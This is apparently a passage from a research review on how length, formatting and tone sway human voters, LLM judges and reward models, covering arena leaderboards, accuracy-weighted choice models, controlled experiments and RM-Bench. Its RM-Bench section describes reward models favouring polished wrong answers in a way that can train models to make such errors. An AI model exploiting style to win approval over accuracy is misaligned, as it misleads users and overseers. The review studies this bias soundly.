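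Compar:IA's own leaderboard adjusts for length and formatting by default. On 27 July 2026, switching the adjustment on moved GPT-5.3 from 47th to first and Mistral Medium 2508 from second to 28th. Many people would find the adjusted order more believable because they expect a leading OpenAI model to beat a mid-range Mistral one. That expectation comes from reputation and other tests, so it cannot validate the method. Some odd results also remain after the adjustment, such as Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, a small and cheap model, ranking well above Gemini 3.1 Pro.

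A single coefficient for all prompts may also adjust some battles too much and others too little. In separate regressions by task, code blocks were associated with higher odds of winning in programming (+13.1%) and lower odds in writing (−6.1%), which nearly cancel in the overall figure. Bold text had a clear positive association with votes on summaries (+34.7%) and advice (+38.9%), but not on translations. The researchers sorted the prompts by keyword and did not check how accurate the sorting was, so the exact figures are uncertain. The pattern still fits Arena's decision to stop using ordinary style control for search.

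### Whether adjustment removes bias or quality

Supporters of style control see it as a correction. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) presents it as a way to rank "underlying capabilities rather than superficial aspects of presentation". In Scale AI's arena, which occasionally asks people to compare two responses during an ordinary chat, a response 2,000 tokens shorter than its rival won 20% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%.

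There is a strong case for adjusting for formatting when it depends on how the arena connects to a model. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini often sent Scale AI text without markdown, and Scale AI chose not to prompt them to use it. Their low ranks were therefore partly due to a setting that another service could change with one line of instructions. Adjusting for markdown alone raised o3 from ninth to fifth.

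The same leaderboard also shows how an adjustment can take away deserved credit. Scale AI adjusts for loading time because voters tended to prefer the slower response, and it suggests that people may take a long wait as a sign of careful thought. But some models are slow because they reason at length before answering, and that reasoning can improve the answer. Adjusting for loading time alone moved the "thinking" version of Claude Opus 4.1 from second to seventh and the ordinary version from second to fourth. In Scale AI's data, thinking versions of Claude did better than ordinary ones on difficult prompts, so at least some of the votes that the adjustment discounts probably rewarded better answers.

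Adjusting for length has the same problem. In the invented example above, suppose the longer response was longer because it answered part of the question that the shorter one skipped. The votes and lengths are unchanged, so the regression still puts B first, but now it penalises A for giving complete answers more often.

Three checks by Zilinskas and colleagues also leave the question open. Models that use more formatting tend to have higher scores, both before the adjustment (a correlation of 0.60) and after it (0.46). This would happen if better models also organised their answers better, but the scores come from the same votes that may be biased. Bold text had its strongest link with votes in battles between low-ranked models, where voters might have rewarded presentation because neither answer was good in other ways, but the votes also determined which models counted as low-ranked. The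 amount of formatting a model uses predicts its change in score almost perfectly, with a correlation of −0.98. A fall after adjustment therefore shows that a model formats heavily, which was already known, and not that voters had overrated it.

Part of the disagreement is about what the ranking is for. The raw ranking shows which model people choose when they see its responses as delivered, layout included, and this may be what someone choosing an assistant for everyday use wants to know. The adjusted ranking is more useful to a company that will show the text in its own format or tell the model how long its answers should be. The adjusted score is only an estimate, however, because people might react differently to responses rewritten to a common length and layout. It also still measures preference, including the effects of confident tone, flattery and anything else the regression does not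 control for.

### Comparing the rankings with benchmarks

If style control mainly removed bias, the adjusted ranking might agree better with tests of ability. Zilinskas and colleagues compared three versions of the Compar:IA ranking with seven external measures. The table gives rank correlations, where 1 means two rankings have the same order and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Measure | What it covers | Models | Raw | Formatting adjusted | Fully adjusted |
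|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Combined results of many benchmarks | 38 | 0.717 | 0.703 | 0.635 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 32 | 0.753 | 0.741 | 0.664 |
| LiveBench | A mixture of subjects | 17 | 0.419 | 0.277 | 0.358 |
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 13 | 0.699 | 0.655 | 0.534 |
| SciCode | Scientific programming | 12 | 0.413 | 0.399 | 0.336 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract visual puzzles | 10 | 0.537 | 0.488 | 0.303 |
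| Aider Polyglot | Programming in several languages | 10 | 0.382 | 0.345 | 0.539 |

Adjusting for formatting lowered the correlation on all seven measures, but the differences are too uncertain to count as evidence of harm. For the Epoch Capabilities Index, the broadest measure, the change was −0.014, with a 95% interval from −0.079 to +0.054, so the true effect could be a small improvement or a somewhat larger loss. The agreement across measures is weaker evidence than seven independent results would be, because many of the same models appear in several rows and a model that is good at one test is often good at others.

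The full adjustment lowered the correlation with the index by 0.081, with an interval from −0.199 to +0.005. The interval barely includes zero, so the loss may be real. A loss is plausible because the full adjustment also discounts varied vocabulary, which may reduce the penalty for models that repeat themselves.

The comparison excludes GPT-5.3 and Mistral Medium 2508 because neither had a matching entry in the Epoch index. These models matter most to the argument because they moved so far on the public leaderboard. The benchmarks also cover mainly science, mathematics and programming, while many people use Compar:IA for help with writing or everyday advice. Adjusting a ranking could make it a better guide to the substance of those answers without bringing it closer to the benchmark results.

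Even a clear result would not settle whether voters are biased. A developer with more money and staff may train a model to reason better and, separately, to format its responses attractively. Formatting would then correlate with ability across models, and adjusting for it would lower the rankings' correlation with benchmarks even though the formatting had not improved any answers.

By contrast, the correlation between Compar:IA's ranking and Arena's style-controlled ranking rose slightly, from 0.768 before the formatting adjustment to 0.808 after it, though the interval for the change again includes zero. Since Arena's ranking also comes from votes, even a real increase would show at most that the two groups of voters agree more once formatting is held constant.

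Zilinskas and colleagues advise arenas to publish the raw and adjusted rankings side by side, to choose the adjustments in advance and to state what each one removes. Readers can then see that the position of a model ranked third in one list and 24th in the other depends on how the rankings treat presentation. Arena already releases both versions for its text, vision, search and document leaderboards. Neither version accounts for whether the responses are true, but Arena added a ranking in July 2026 that also considers factual accuracy, according to its *Product Changelog*.

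## Estimating the value of accuracy and style together

Style control cannot compare style with accuracy, because its regression has no measure of whether each response is correct. Apart from style, the regression includes only one score for each model. LMSYS expected these scores to come closer to a model's "intrinsic ability" after controlling for style, but they do not vary between a model's responses. If a model explains a tax rule correctly to one user and wrongly to another, the regression uses the same score in both battles, so the coefficient for length can include part of users' preference for accuracy.

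Accuracy varies far more within models than between them. In *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026) had an LLM judge score the accuracy of about 257,000 Arena responses. Differences between the models' averages accounted for only 9% of the variance in these scores. Hard prompts and mistakes by the judge explain some of the rest, but a model's average is still a poor guide to the accuracy of any one response. The researchers therefore added each response's accuracy score to a statistical model of the votes, which puts accuracy and style on the same scale.

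### A choice model with an accuracy score

The data come from two public releases of Arena votes, covering June to August 2024 and April to July 2025, and include 128,317 battles in English between 105 models. Fradkin and colleagues mainly wanted to know how much a service could gain by matching responses to each user's tastes, so they first had to estimate what voters value.

They measured thirteen style features:

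- length
- counts of ordered lists, unordered lists, headings and bold phrases
- whether the response contains a table, an emoji or a link
- reading ease
- positive or negative tone
- assertive or tentative wording.

The language model GLM 5.2 scored each response for accuracy from 0 to 10, seeing only the prompt and that response. It was told to ignore style, length and helpfulness. A 10 means that every checkable claim is correct, a 6 or 7 allows a minor error, and a 0 or 1 means that the response is fundamentally wrong or made up. One response that gave the right dates for China's college entrance exam in 2023 and 2024, but wrongly added that the exam usually falls on the last weekend of June, scored 5. For purely creative requests, the score reflects consistency and whether the response follows the instructions. About 40% of responses scored 10, and about 15% scored 3 or less.

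In simplified form, the value V of a response to a user is:

V = m + γ1z1 + … + γ13z13 − a × L(s)

- **m** is the appeal of the language model that wrote the response, beyond its measured accuracy and style.
- **z1 to z13** are the style features, and each **γ** is the user's taste for that feature. Tastes vary between users and with the prompt.
- **L(s)** is the value that a response loses by scoring s instead of 10, so L(10) is zero. The researchers assume only that a lower score never costs less than a higher one. A drop from 4 to 3 can therefore cost more than a drop from 10 to 9.
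- **a** is the weight that the user puts on accuracy. It averages 1 across users and cannot be negative.

The full equation also allows for the response's position on the screen and for users who prefer certain kinds of model, such as reasoning models. "Both are bad" is a third option with its own value, and a tie counts as half a win for each side. If the user does not reject both responses, the Bradley–Terry formula gives the probability that A wins, using the difference in V instead of the difference between the models' scores.

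### The estimates as win rates

V is measured in logits (log odds), so a difference in V converts directly into a win rate. For the average user on an average prompt, a score of 7 lowers V by 0.29 logits compared with a perfect response by the same model in the same style. The perfect response therefore has odds of exp(0.29) = 1.34 of beating the one that scored 7, and wins 1.34/2.34 = 57% of the time. A score of 3 lowers V by 1.3 logits, so the difference between 7 and 3 is 1.3 − 0.29 = 1.01 logits. The response that scored 7 has odds of exp(1.01) = 2.75 and wins 73% of the time.

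| Difference between two otherwise identical responses | Logits | Win odds | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of 7 rather than 3 | 1.01 | 2.75 | 73% |
| One standard deviation longer | 0.39 | 1.48 | 60% |
| Accuracy of 10 rather than 7 | 0.29 | 1.34 | 57% |
| Contains a table | 0.16 | 1.17 | 54% |
| Contains an emoji | 0.10 | 1.11 | 52% |
| Positive rather than neutral tone | 0.04 | 1.04 | 51% |
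| Tentative rather than neutral wording | −0.10 | 0.90 | 48% |

Fradkin and colleagues conclude that accuracy is the most valued attribute of a response, but that depends on the size of the error, because serious errors lose many more votes than small ones. They measure length on a logarithmic scale. A tenth of responses had 81 tokens or fewer and a tenth had 1,700 or more, so one standard deviation corresponds to roughly three times the length. A response that scores 7 for accuracy and is three times as long as a perfect one would gain 0.39 logits from its length and lose 0.29 from its lower accuracy. The net advantage of 0.10 logits is enough to win 52% of the time. To make up for a drop from 7 to 3, the response would have to be about twenty times as long.

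The range of scores that responses receive supports the researchers' conclusion. Combining the losses with the share of responses at each score gives a standard deviation of about 0.8 logits for accuracy, twice the figure for length. But the two responses to a prompt had the same score in nearly 40% of the battles that ended in a win or a tie, so measured accuracy could not affect the result of those battles. When the scores differed, the higher-scoring response won 58% of the time, counting ties as half a win and before any adjustment for style.

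The effect of positive tone is small, whereas very positive responses had a large advantage in Arena's raw figures. Much of that advantage probably came from other qualities of those responses, and Arena had warned that a positive tone might accompany better answers. The comparison is rough because the two studies define tone differently.

### Users who seem indifferent to accuracy

According to the main estimate, 16% of users put no weight on judged accuracy. This figure depends heavily on an assumption about how the weights vary. Fradkin and colleagues ruled out negative weights, which would indicate a preference for less accurate answers. When they allowed negative weights, the choice model fitted the votes about equally well, and an estimated 10% of users mildly preferred the less accurate response.

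A version with three groups of users predicted held-out votes better than either of the other two versions. Its groups are the 35% of users with a weight near zero, the 48% with about a fifth of the average weight, and the 17% with more than five times the average. The researchers kept the original version because it describes a continuous range of users with one extra number. All three versions imply that users differ greatly, but the data do not establish how many are indifferent.

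These are not necessarily fixed types of people, either. The analysis treats every battle as coming from a different user, so someone who cares about accuracy when asking about tax but not when asking for a joke could appear as two users. The choice model does allow for some differences between prompts. Accuracy counted for less on prompts where long, heavily formatted answers tended to win. A one-standard-deviation move towards such prompts lowers a perfect response's win rate against a response scoring 7 from 57% to 54%.

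### Benchmark scores and the appeal of a model

Fradkin and colleagues also compared each language model's appeal with its score on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, which at the time averaged seven benchmarks. They used a simpler version of the choice model, which assumes that all users have the same tastes. When this version included no data on individual responses, a score ten points higher on the index was associated with 0.25 logits more appeal, enough to win 56% of battles. When they added accuracy and style, the difference in appeal fell to 0.11 logits, enough to win 53%.

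About half of the advantage of more capable models therefore seems to come from responses that are more accurate or better presented. The researchers added accuracy and style at the same time, so the drop in that advantage does not show how much each contributed. The other half could come from qualities that neither measure captures, such as relevance or depth, or from extra training in conversation.

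### How much of a year's improvement came from style

Caoui (2025), in *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs*, a preliminary draft, uses votes from the same two periods to ask why language models became more valuable to users between July 2024 and July 2025. The calculation has four steps:

1. Estimate from the votes how much users value a model's capabilities (benchmark scores, the amount of text it can handle and whether it is a reasoning model) and the style of its responses.
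2. Weight the different kinds of prompt by their share of ChatGPT use.
3. Calculate the value to the average user of the models available in each year.
4. Repeat the calculation for 2025 with every model's style set to the 2024 average.

The value rose from 4.60 to 6.35 logits. With style held at its 2024 average, it would have risen only to 5.66. Caoui therefore attributes 61% of the gain to model intelligence ((5.66 − 4.60)/(6.35 − 4.60)). The share is 71% for coding and 56% for practical advice. These figures assume that users pick the best model for each prompt. If they always use one company's models, the overall share is 58%.

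The remaining 39% comes from changes in length, formatting, readability and tone. Length probably accounts for much of it, because the average response in Caoui's data grew from 563 to 995 tokens and length had the largest coefficient of any style feature. Caoui acknowledges that a longer response may be more complete and accurate, in which case some of the 39% should be attributed to intelligence. A planned check would count length as part of intelligence, but its appendix is still blank in the draft.

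The 61% may also be too high, because it includes the benefit of having more models to choose from. Caoui's list grew from 11 models to 22. In this kind of calculation, doubling the number of equally good models adds ln(2) = 0.69 logits even if none is more intelligent than before. That is about two-thirds of the 1.06 logits that Caoui attributes to intelligence. The new models differed from the old ones, so the true contribution of variety could be larger or smaller.

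Unlike Fradkin and colleagues, Caoui has no accuracy score for individual responses and uses each model's capabilities as a proxy for correctness. Their estimates for some style features are still similar. A table is worth 0.21 logits in Caoui's analysis and 0.16 in Fradkin and colleagues', and an emoji is worth 0.09 and 0.10, respectively. Tables and emojis therefore do not seem to be popular mainly because they appear in more accurate responses, at least as the judge measured accuracy.

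Caoui also found that higher scores on knowledge tests went with greater appeal on every kind of prompt. Higher scores on coding tests went with greater appeal on mathematics and programming prompts, but with lower appeal on at least half of the prompts for writing, casual conversation and information. Caoui suggests that developers may improve coding ability in ways that reduce fluency. Models that are good at coding may also differ from other models in ways the analysis does not measure.

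### Whether the judge measures accuracy

GLM 5.2 may reward style despite its instructions, since four of the five LLM judges in *Judging the Judges* (2026) strongly favoured formatted text even when the content was identical. This would make style look less important than it is. If the judge scores formatted responses too high on accuracy, a formatted response that scores 7 is less accurate than a plain one that scores 7. Voters who notice the formatted response's errors will mark it down, which hides some of their preference for formatting.

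Random errors by the judge instead make accuracy look less important and shift some of its estimated effect to any style feature that accompanies it. The two kinds of error therefore push the estimates for style in opposite directions, and the net effect is unknown.

To check GLM's scores, Fradkin and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 rescore the responses in 1,400 battles. They grouped the scores into low (0–3), middle (4–6) and high (7–10) bands. When they weighted the results to match the full data, Claude and GLM agreed on the band for 81% of responses, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.60. Claude agreed with 91% of GLM's high ratings, but only 46% of its middle ones.

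The comparison between 7 and 3 is fairly safe, because it spans the high and low bands. The comparison between 10 and 7 is less safe, because both scores are in the high band and the 81% does not show whether the judges can tell them apart. Votes also depend on which of two responses is better. When each judge gave the two responses different scores, the judges agreed on the better one 84% of the time.

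The two judges' disagreements about the band were not significantly related to length, tables or emojis. They probably would have been if only one judge had a strong bias towards these features, but comparing the judges cannot reveal a bias they share. A check by human experts with access to sources would be more convincing.

The judge also does not score completeness, because its instructions exclude helpfulness. A correct one-line answer can score 10 even if the user needed three paragraphs. The 60% win rate for longer responses may therefore partly reflect completeness.

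### Whether voters can recognise accuracy

Accuracy may get a low weight because users don't notice errors, even if they care about being correctly informed. Suppose voters notice a minor mistake in a quarter of battles and choose the perfect response in 78% of those, but split evenly in the rest. The perfect response then wins 0.25 × 78% + 0.75 × 50% = 57% of battles, the same as the estimate for a 10 against a 7. Voters who always noticed the mistake but cared little about it would produce the same result.

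Votes on responses with citations suggest that many errors do go unnoticed. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected about 12,000 votes on models that search the web. For about 800 conversations, an automated system compared each claim with the page cited for it. In the regression on votes, the coefficient was 0.285 for citations that supported the claim and 0.273 for irrelevant citations. Voters seem to have rewarded citations, often without checking the cited pages.

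The experts who vote on answers about scientific literature on *SciArena* (2025) were more discerning, and clearly preferred citations that were relevant and supported the text. Length also had a smaller coefficient there (0.141) than on Search Arena (0.334). *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that people penalised answers whose citations did not match the reference list. Readers can spot that mistake without opening a source, but checking whether a source supports a claim takes time and often some knowledge of the subject.

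The estimates of Fradkin and colleagues therefore describe how strongly accuracy affects votes under ordinary conditions, when people vote quickly and often cannot check a response's claims. They probably understate how much users would value accuracy if they knew which claims were false.

### Newer models and changing standards

The most recent votes are from July 2025, and Fradkin and colleagues acknowledge that the latest models are much better than those in their sample. If current models make fewer serious errors, more battles will pair responses that both score 7 or higher, where accuracy has little effect on the vote. Style could then decide more battles even if users care about accuracy as much as before.

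Users' standards may also have changed. Chen and colleagues followed pairs of unchanged models on Arena from May 2023 to August 2024 and found that the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Fradkin and colleagues combine votes from 2024 and 2025 without allowing for such a change, which could distort their estimates of when users reject both responses. The change is less likely to distort the win rates in the table above, because they concern the choice between two responses. In Chen and colleagues' data for 2024, the stronger model's share of the votes that produced a winner did not change over time. This suggests that the rankings of older models were stable, but voters could still have changed how they weigh accuracy against style.

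## Experiments that change presentation and hold content fixed

Researchers who analyze user votes can control only for features that someone has measured. An experimenter can avoid this problem by presenting the same answer in several styles. If every version states the same facts and readers are randomly assigned to versions, any difference in average rating beyond sampling error comes from the presentation.

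Planting an error does the reverse, changing whether the answer is true but not how polished it is. The two methods work best together. In an invented example, 400 people read an explanation of why water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain and say whether it is correct. The correct version gives lower air pressure as the cause, and the flawed one gives a lack of oxygen. Each version is written in a plain style and an elaborate one, and 100 people read each of the four texts.

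| Share who judge the explanation correct | Plain | Elaborate |
|---|---|---|
| Correct version | 70% | 85% |
| Flawed version | 40% | 55% |
| Difference | 30 points | 30 points |

The elaborate style makes both versions more believable, but readers still tell them apart equally well. If 75% had accepted the elaborate flawed version, the difference would have shrunk to 10 points, and the style would also be making the error harder to notice. An experiment that used only correct answers could not detect that second effect.

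Such a test needs three things:

- A check that the content survived the rewriting. People usually compare each original with its new version, ideally without knowing how the raters responded.
- Random assignment of versions to readers. Otherwise people who like long answers, or who know the subject, might read more of one version. An LLM judge can score every version separately without remembering the others, so chance matters less there.
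- A question about accuracy that is separate from overall liking. If people give an elaborate answer a higher overall score, they may believe it more or simply enjoy it more.

### Deliberately flawed answers

Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, created machine-written answers with deliberate flaws: factual errors, grammatical errors or too short a length. Crowdworkers, experts and language models compared the answers and rated those with factual errors more favourably than the short or ungrammatical ones.

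Factual errors are harder to notice than grammatical ones, so this does not establish that people care more about grammar than about truth. The ranking also depends on how severe the planted flaws are. A wrong date in a biography and a wrong dose of a medicine are both factual errors, but readers would presumably penalize them differently.

Wu and Aji proposed rating separate qualities instead of asking for one overall verdict, but this did not significantly improve the crowdworkers' evaluations. If the crowdworkers had noticed the errors and given them little weight, a separate question about accuracy should have helped. The result therefore fits better with the explanation that they missed the errors.

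### Assertive wording and missed errors

In the first experiment of *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023), one group of crowdworkers scored 900 texts from 1 to 5 for overall quality, and a separate group marked ten types of error, including factual errors, in the same texts. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score most, while factual errors lowered it much less.

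The experiment also included some responses written for a different prompt. Crowdworkers correctly marked these as irrelevant, but they also reported more factual errors in them, despite instructions to judge facts regardless of the request. A poor overall impression seems to have made them doubt the facts too. Conversely, people who had just checked a text for errors gave overall scores that tracked those errors more closely. This is a good reason to have separate groups check for errors and give overall scores.

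The second experiment varied the tone. Five language models wrote news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, sometimes with a hidden instruction to sound cautious and uncertain or authoritative and persuasive. Other instructions asked for simple or complex language. The experiment covered 1,500 responses and 7,200 annotations, and the researchers checked 300 responses themselves to estimate the true error rates. The table shows the percentage of responses in which each group found a factual error, excluding refusals.

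| Hidden instruction | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Sound cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Sound assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

In cautious responses, crowdworkers reported errors about 57% as often as the researchers did. The figure was 21% for ordinary responses and 9% for assertive ones. The crowdworkers had been instructed to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, so many probably skipped this step when a response sounded confident. Complex language did not have the same effect on the errors they reported.

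The models wrote a new response under each instruction, so the experiment did not hold the content fixed. For example, one model gave a recipe for sloe gin when it had no instruction about tone. When told to sound cautious, it replied that it knew little about sloe gin and described how to make ordinary gin. That instruction also raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%.

The researchers' own check makes up for some of this, but it is small. It covered 300 responses, about 60 for each of five instructions, so the difference between 12.5% and 24.6% is roughly six flawed responses against 14. It is uncertain whether the assertive responses contained more errors, but the case for a bias does not depend on that. Crowdworkers reported less than a third as many errors in assertive responses as in cautious ones, and the researchers found no evidence that the assertive responses were more accurate.

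### Longer explanations

An experiment in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) varied the length of a model's explanation and how certain it sounded, with three levels of each. People were least confident in an answer when the explanation included "I am not sure", more confident when it included "I am somewhat sure", and most confident when it expressed certainty. Longer explanations also raised their confidence, but did not help them distinguish right answers from wrong ones. In the invented table above, elaboration likewise makes both true and false answers more believable.

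In a smaller experiment, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (*Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, 2026) tested whether length affects people's ability to catch errors. They gave 24 professionals 15 critical-thinking questions, each with an answer and step-by-step reasoning from GPT-5. The answers ranged from 42 to 150 words. In seven of them, they changed the conclusion but not the reasoning. Participants judged whether each answer was correct. The table shows the estimated share of correct judgements, with 95% intervals.

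| Length of the answer | Flawed answers | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 25% (13–42%) | 71% (53–85%) |
| Medium | 54% (36–71%) | 81% (72–88%) |
| Long | 31% (17–49%) | 79% (54–93%) |

Participants accepted about three-quarters of the short flawed answers, although each conclusion contradicted the reasoning above it. This is good evidence that people can approve a wrong answer even when they need no outside knowledge to see the error.

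The evidence about length is much weaker, because the researchers did not write short, medium and long versions of the same answer. They sorted 15 different answers by length, so each length group has only two or three flawed answers on average. The errors in the medium-length answers may simply have been easier to spot.

Other changes in presentation may have little effect on how well people judge their own decisions. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) compared four explanation conditions on two sets of prediction tasks. More confident people tended to be more accurate, and the researchers found no evidence that the type of explanation substantially changed this relationship.

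### Warmth and personal tailoring

In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) found no sign that friendly language wins people over in the way assertive language does. They analysed the responses of 407 people in Britain who had read about a fictional city planning a flood barrier. Experts had recommended setting money aside for the project's risks, which would leave less for other public services. Participants approved or rejected this budget and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100. They answered both questions again after talking to an assistant built on GPT-5.4, which argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks.

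Each participant used one of four assistants, assigned at random. The warm assistants praised the user's question and added emojis, while the neutral ones did not. The tailored assistants explained their points with analogies from the user's work, studies or hobbies. All four used the same prewritten arguments. Participants rated the warm assistants as warmer and the tailored ones as more personal.

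The neutral assistant without tailoring persuaded people most. Adding either warmth or tailoring alone made people's loss of confidence in the experts about 7 points smaller. Adding both made it only 3.6 points smaller, a difference that could be due to chance. Yazan and colleagues suggest that praise and personal references may have made the attempt to persuade more obvious, but they did not test this.

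Neither warmth nor tailoring had a detectable effect on trust or on the final decision. With every version of the assistant, between 54% and 60% of the participants who had first approved the budget rejected it after the conversation. Only 9.5% of those who had first rejected it changed to approval. The content of the arguments, or the fact that they came last, probably mattered more than their presentation.

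The effects on confidence are fairly fragile. With 407 participants, the study could reliably detect only effects somewhat larger than the ones it found, and estimates near that limit often shrink in replications. Tailoring added about 21 words to each answer, and both warmth and tailoring made the text easier to read. When the researchers controlled for length and readability, the separate effects of warmth and tailoring were no longer significant, but the advantage of combining them remained.

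Participants in the experiment did not choose between assistants. If they had, many might have chosen the warm one even though it persuaded them less. The scenario also had no right answer, so the results do not show whether warmth makes people more likely to accept false statements.

### LLM judges and scientific ideas

LLM judges can score thousands of rewritten texts, which makes much larger experiments possible. In *Style Wins, Substance Loses*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) took research ideas from 600 papers and had DeepSeek-V3 write 15 versions of each. Some versions changed only the presentation, for example by adding words, a grand vision or greater confidence. Others removed the substance, introduced faulty logic or added useful detail. Six LLM judges scored the ideas on novelty, feasibility, significance, rigour and clarity under three conditions: with no background literature,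 with papers from the same field, and with papers chosen for each idea.

Ji and colleagues used three measures:

- The style bias index is the average size of the score change caused by style. Its formula compares the styled version and a simple paraphrase with a plain version, but the plain version's score cancels out. What remains is the gap between the styled version and the paraphrase, whichever is higher.
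- The substance recognition rate is the share of pairs in which the judge gives the better idea a higher score.
- The adversarial win rate is the share of pairs in which a good idea in plain language outscores a weak one in persuasive language.

The four general-purpose judges had an average style bias index of 0.566, a substance recognition rate of 50.4% and an adversarial win rate of 55.4%. Rates near 50% do not necessarily indicate guessing here, because equal scores count as failures and a judge that gave every idea the same score would get 0% on both. OpenReviewer, a model trained to review papers, came close to this. When it received papers from the same field, its style bias index was only 0.078, but it never scored the better idea higher. A low style bias index is therefore useful only if the judge can also recognise substance.

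Results also varied widely between judges. When given no background literature, Qwen3.5-4B scored the good plain idea above the weak persuasive one in 94% of pairs, DeepSeek-V3.2 in 75% and Llama-3.1-8B in 1%. All six judges were open models and several were small, so the averages may not apply to the strongest current models.

Style changed clarity scores the most, by an average of 1.185. This is not necessarily a bias, because a wordy version of an idea can be less clear. The change of 0.702 for feasibility is harder to defend, since new wording does not make a project easier to carry out.

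When Ji and colleagues ranked all 600 ideas, restyling them changed 4.6% of the top five and 15.9% of the top 30. These changes could affect which ideas receive funding or a trial. Telling the judges to consider the influence of style made little difference. Training a small model to describe each text's style to the judge helped more, raising the adversarial win rate to 89.9%. The style bias index fell only to 0.501, so the descriptions worked mainly by helping judges recognise substance.

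Two people compared 320 originals with their restyled versions to check the rewriting, and found that 93.1% of the pairs kept the scientific substance and 90.9% kept the same apparent quality. In a breakdown of 240 pairs, 97.5% of simple paraphrases kept the substance, compared with 87.5% of versions that combined a grand vision, claims of novelty and practical promises. The strongest changes in style were thus the most likely to change the idea, so some of the movement in the rankings may reflect altered content.

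### How RM-Bench tests reward models

Reward models need a similar test, because one that scores polished errors highly can train other models to make them. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a one-sentence explanation of Schrödinger's cat. A reward model gave 4.48 to the correct version, which mentions quantum superposition, and 4.47 to a version that wrongly replaces "superposition" with "entanglement". Adding a final clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong version had a much larger effect, raising its reward to 4.66.

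RM-Bench tests reward models on chat, mathematics, programming and safety. Each prompt has a correct and an incorrect response. For safety prompts, a correct response refuses a harmful request or answers a harmless one. GPT-4o prepared each response in three styles: concise, detailed in plain text, and detailed with markdown. Pairing every correct version with every incorrect version gives nine comparisons per prompt, and a reward model passes a comparison if it gives the correct response a higher reward.

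| | Incorrect, concise | Incorrect, detailed | Incorrect, with markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct, concise** | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| **Correct, detailed** | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| **Correct, with markdown** | Easy | Easy | Normal |

The correct response is more elaborate in the easy comparisons, and the incorrect response is more elaborate in the hard ones. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) explains that a reward model that ignores style should do equally well on all three kinds of comparison, while one that relies on length or markdown does well on the easy comparisons and badly on the hard ones. Guessing gives 50% accuracy.

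| Reward model | Results from | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 2024 | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 2024 | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 2024 | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 2025 | 90.3% | 78.0% | 54.8% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 2025 | 91.9% | 85.7% | 70.1% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B-40M | 2025 | 97.6% | 96.9% | 93.5% |

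The first Skywork model had the best overall average in 2024, but it ranked the more elaborate incorrect response above the correct one in just over half of the hard comparisons. It often ranked the correct response higher when the styles matched, so style was overriding its ability to detect correctness. SOLAR had the opposite bias and did worst when the correct response was more elaborate.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) shows that a reward model can largely overcome this weakness, and attributes much of the improvement to better preference data. The strongest model in the paper lost about four points between the easy and hard comparisons, while the smallest lost more than 35.

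Not all newer models show this progress. *SteerRM* (2026) describes a way to suppress the features inside a reward model that respond to formatting. The method raised one Gemma-based model's hard score from 39.1% to 44.8% and left its normal score almost unchanged. With a hard score still below 50%, the model preferred the more elaborate incorrect response more often than not.

According to *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026), earlier corrections for style raised scores on the hard comparisons but lowered them on the easy ones. Some loss on the easy comparisons is expected, because a reward model that relies on style gets many of them right only because of style. A lower score on the normal comparisons would be more worrying, because style doesn't help there.

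Some reward models score correctness and verbosity separately. Liu and colleagues tested whether this keeps the two distinct in Nemotron-4-340B-Reward. Its correctness scores clearly separated right from wrong responses to the safety prompts, but the scores for right and wrong responses overlapped heavily in mathematics and programming. Scoring correctness separately did not make the score reliable, just as separate ratings did not significantly improve the crowdworkers' evaluations in Wu and Aji's study.

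### When a rewrite changes what the reader learns

RM-Bench's concise responses are summaries of the detailed ones, so the versions differ in content as well as style. In the chat prompts, a correct concise response averages 40 tokens, while an incorrect detailed one averages 406. The longer response may contain a dozen true and useful statements alongside its error. A reward model could score it higher because of that information, although this is a weak justification if the error concerns the main point.

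Removing the markdown also changed the content. GPT-4o was told to remove only the formatting, but correct responses to the safety prompts shrank from 385 tokens to 172, which is more than asterisks and heading marks can account for. The programming responses are closer to a pure test of formatting, because they shrank only from 664 tokens to 628.

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) treats a perfect rewrite, in which only the chosen feature changes, as impossible to produce in practice. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, offer a partial remedy, which is to rewrite each response twice. They noticed that GPT-4o nearly always corrects spelling mistakes, whatever else it has been told to change. Suppose a reward model gives 0.3 points for a positive tone and 0.5 for correct spelling:

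| Text | Tone | Spelling | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Negative | Mistakes | 2.0 |
| Rewrite | Positive | Corrected | 2.8 |
| Rewrite of the rewrite | Negative | Corrected | 2.5 |

A positive tone adds 0.3 points, based on comparing the first rewrite with the second, which are both spelled correctly. Comparing the first rewrite with the original gives 0.8 points because it also includes the effect of correcting the spelling.

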